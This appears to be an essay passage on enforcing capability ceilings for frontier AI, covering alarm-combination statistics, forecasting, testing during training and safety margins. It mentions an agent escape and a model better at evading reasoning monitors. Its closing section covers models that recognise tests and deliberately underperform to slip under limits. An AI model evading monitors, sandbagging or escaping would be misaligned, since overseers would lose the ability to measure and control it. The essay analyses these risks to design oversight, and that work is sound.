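Developers have less reason to fake a low score on a capability index than a bad pretraining loss. Customers don't care about the loss, but a company that wants a lower capability score has to make its product worse or lie about it, and auditors have a good chance of catching the lie. A milder way to understate ability is to test a model in a weaker configuration. Anthropic's comparison tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. A company close to a limit would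 have a strong reason to report the weaker configuration, so the rule would have to specify the tools and the amount of inference compute.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, offers ways to measure how much of the company's AI research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures are useful for seeing whether people are losing control of AI development, which an ability test might miss.

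Anyone writing a rule with several measures has to decide how to combine them. Suppose there are four, each with an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent. If any one alarm is enough to stop development, the rule catches 99.8% of dangerous models but also stops 34% of safe ones. If all four alarms are required, it stops almost no safe models but catches only 41% of dangerous ones. Requiring only one alarm is the natural choice for a ceiling that must never fail, but developers would often object because it stops so many safe models.

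Kaplan also relies on outside evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this, and that Amodei wants to make it law. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what such access can achieve. METR saw extensive private data and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting Anthropic's alone.

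In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) doubts that evaluators have enough to verify yet. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. These problems count strongly against using such measures to justify raising a limit, but less against using them to impose one, because uncertainty about safety is a reason to be cautious.

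### Why the decisive test may come too late

Even with good tests, a ceiling on ability faces a problem of timing:

1. A ceiling holds only if inspectors can stop a developer before it makes a system above the ceiling.
2. Before training, inspectors can check only the inputs, such as compute, data and methods.
3. The inputs do not determine how capable the system will be.
4. Tests of ability can determine it, but they need a trained model.
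5. Therefore, no check is both early enough and decisive.

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute limits partly for this reason. Regulators can apply them before uncontrollable abilities emerge, whereas tests for dangerous abilities miss failures that nobody thought to look for. But compute limits have the weakness described in the third premise, so they give regulators an earlier but uncertain indication of whether a model is dangerous.

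One could reject the first premise, because a model that exceeds the limit may do no harm if it stays in a locked laboratory until inspectors have tested it and ordered its deletion. Similarly, Kaplan supports a wait before companies use a new model in research, because the wait leaves time for tests. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the model staying in the laboratory, and OpenAI's agents have already escaped once.

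Rules that apply only at release avoid the timing problem because they let companies keep powerful models for internal use. In an October roadmap, Anthropic acknowledged that policies against deploying dangerous models may need a companion policy on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A ceiling on what anyone may build does not avoid the timing problem, so it requires forecasting a model's abilities, testing the model during training or leaving a margin.

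### Forecasting from smaller runs

Developers can train a series of small models and extrapolate from their results to predict a large model's performance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also describes predicting the model's success on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth.

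Some abilities are harder to forecast because they appear suddenly. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

An evaluator who counted only completed attacks would see almost none from the weaker models and then a rapid rise. Scoring each step would have given earlier warning. People can therefore forecast much better by choosing what to measure, provided that they know the steps. Anthropic still lists the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its risk assessment.

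Forecasts also depend on how people will use the model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted models' general ratings from their release dates, then used those ratings to predict scores on practical tests. For the start of 2026, it forecast a score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified of 54% for agents with basic tools and instructions, and 87% for agents with highly optimised ones. If a law had set the limit at 70%, inspectors would have needed to know which kind of agent people would build.

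### Testing during training

Inspectors could also test a model while it is still in training. Suppose a run lasts 90 days, inspectors test the model every ten days, and results take five days. In the worst case, the model exceeds the limit just after a test, such as the one on day 60. The next test is on day 70 and its result arrives on day 75, by which time the developer has used 1.25 times (75/60) the compute that the limit allowed. A small margin in the limit would cover this excess.

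This is the best reply to the timing argument because it requires a forecast over a few days instead of one across a thousandfold gap in compute. Moonshot's experience supports it, since the company noticed Kimi's hacking ability growing steadily as later training continued.

Its weakness is that an unfinished model can look less capable than it will be. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights near the end of pretraining, which improves the model, and reinforcement learning can then improve it much more. To find out what a half-trained model could become, inspectors would have to copy it and finish the training themselves. If the result was above the ceiling, they would have built a forbidden system, though they could do this in a secure facility and delete the copy afterwards.

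### How large the margin must be

People can keep improving a model after its developer finishes training it. Open Philanthropy uses the term "post-training enhancements" for techniques that change either the model's weights, such as fine-tuning, or how people use the model, such as better instructions, tools and agent software. In 2025 it warned that researchers did not yet understand how these techniques would affect performance.

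Tom Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the gains from techniques applied after initial training in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They expressed each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have raised a model's score by the same amount. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures came from published results on particular tests, and a technique that helps with one task may not help with another.

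Training models to reason at length improved them about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute, according to the newer estimate, which falls within that range. A margin based on known techniques can still be too small, since nobody reviewing the methods of 2023 could have measured the gain from this training.

If later improvements have the same effect as multiplying training compute by G, a developer has to stop training at 1/G of the compute that would reach the ceiling without them. For example, if a model built with today's methods would reach the ceiling at 10^27 operations without later improvements, and G is 10, training must stop at 10^26. The developer gives up 90% of the compute that the ceiling seems to allow. The table also shows how long frontier compute would take to grow by a factor of G at its recent rate of about fivefold a year.

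| Gain after training | Training must stop at | Growth given up |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2 × 10^26 | 1 year |
| 10-fold | 10^26 | 1.4 years |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 1.9 years |
| 100-fold | 10^25 | 2.9 years |

If inspectors set the ceiling as a test score, they need to express the margin in points. If each doubling of compute adds three points to a capability index, a tenfold gain adds about ten. With a ceiling of 180, the developer would have to stop when the model scored 170. The margin needs to cover only the improvements missing from the test, so inspectors can reduce it by testing the model with the best available tools.

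Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so the margin has to cover every improvement people will ever make. If the gain is tenfold at release and doubles each year, it reaches 320-fold after five years. If the gains never ended, no finite margin would be enough, and a regulator who took this seriously would have to forbid releasing the weights of models well below the ceiling.

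### Models that recognise a test

A margin for better tools assumes that the model performs as well as it can in the test. Recent models can often detect when they are being tested. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs of this than in its earlier models, and found that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). A model that detects a test isn't necessarily hiding anything, but its good behaviour in that test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

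The same difficulty affects Kaplan's evidence that stronger pretraining makes models safer. Anthropic put four models through an automated audit in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. According to 机器之心, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. The larger models may be better behaved or better at recognising an audit, so Kaplan rightly calls the evidence preliminary.

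A model could evade a limit on ability by deliberately doing badly on the tests. Anthropic argued in its August risk report that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but it listed both hidden abilities and undetected test awareness among the limitations of that argument. Inspectors could briefly train a copy of the model on the task to see whether its score jumps, as Larsen and colleagues suggest for detecting a disguised pretraining loss. That should expose many hidden abilities, though it works best where inspectors already know what a good answer looks like. They may have no good answers to train on if the ability exceeds any human expert's.
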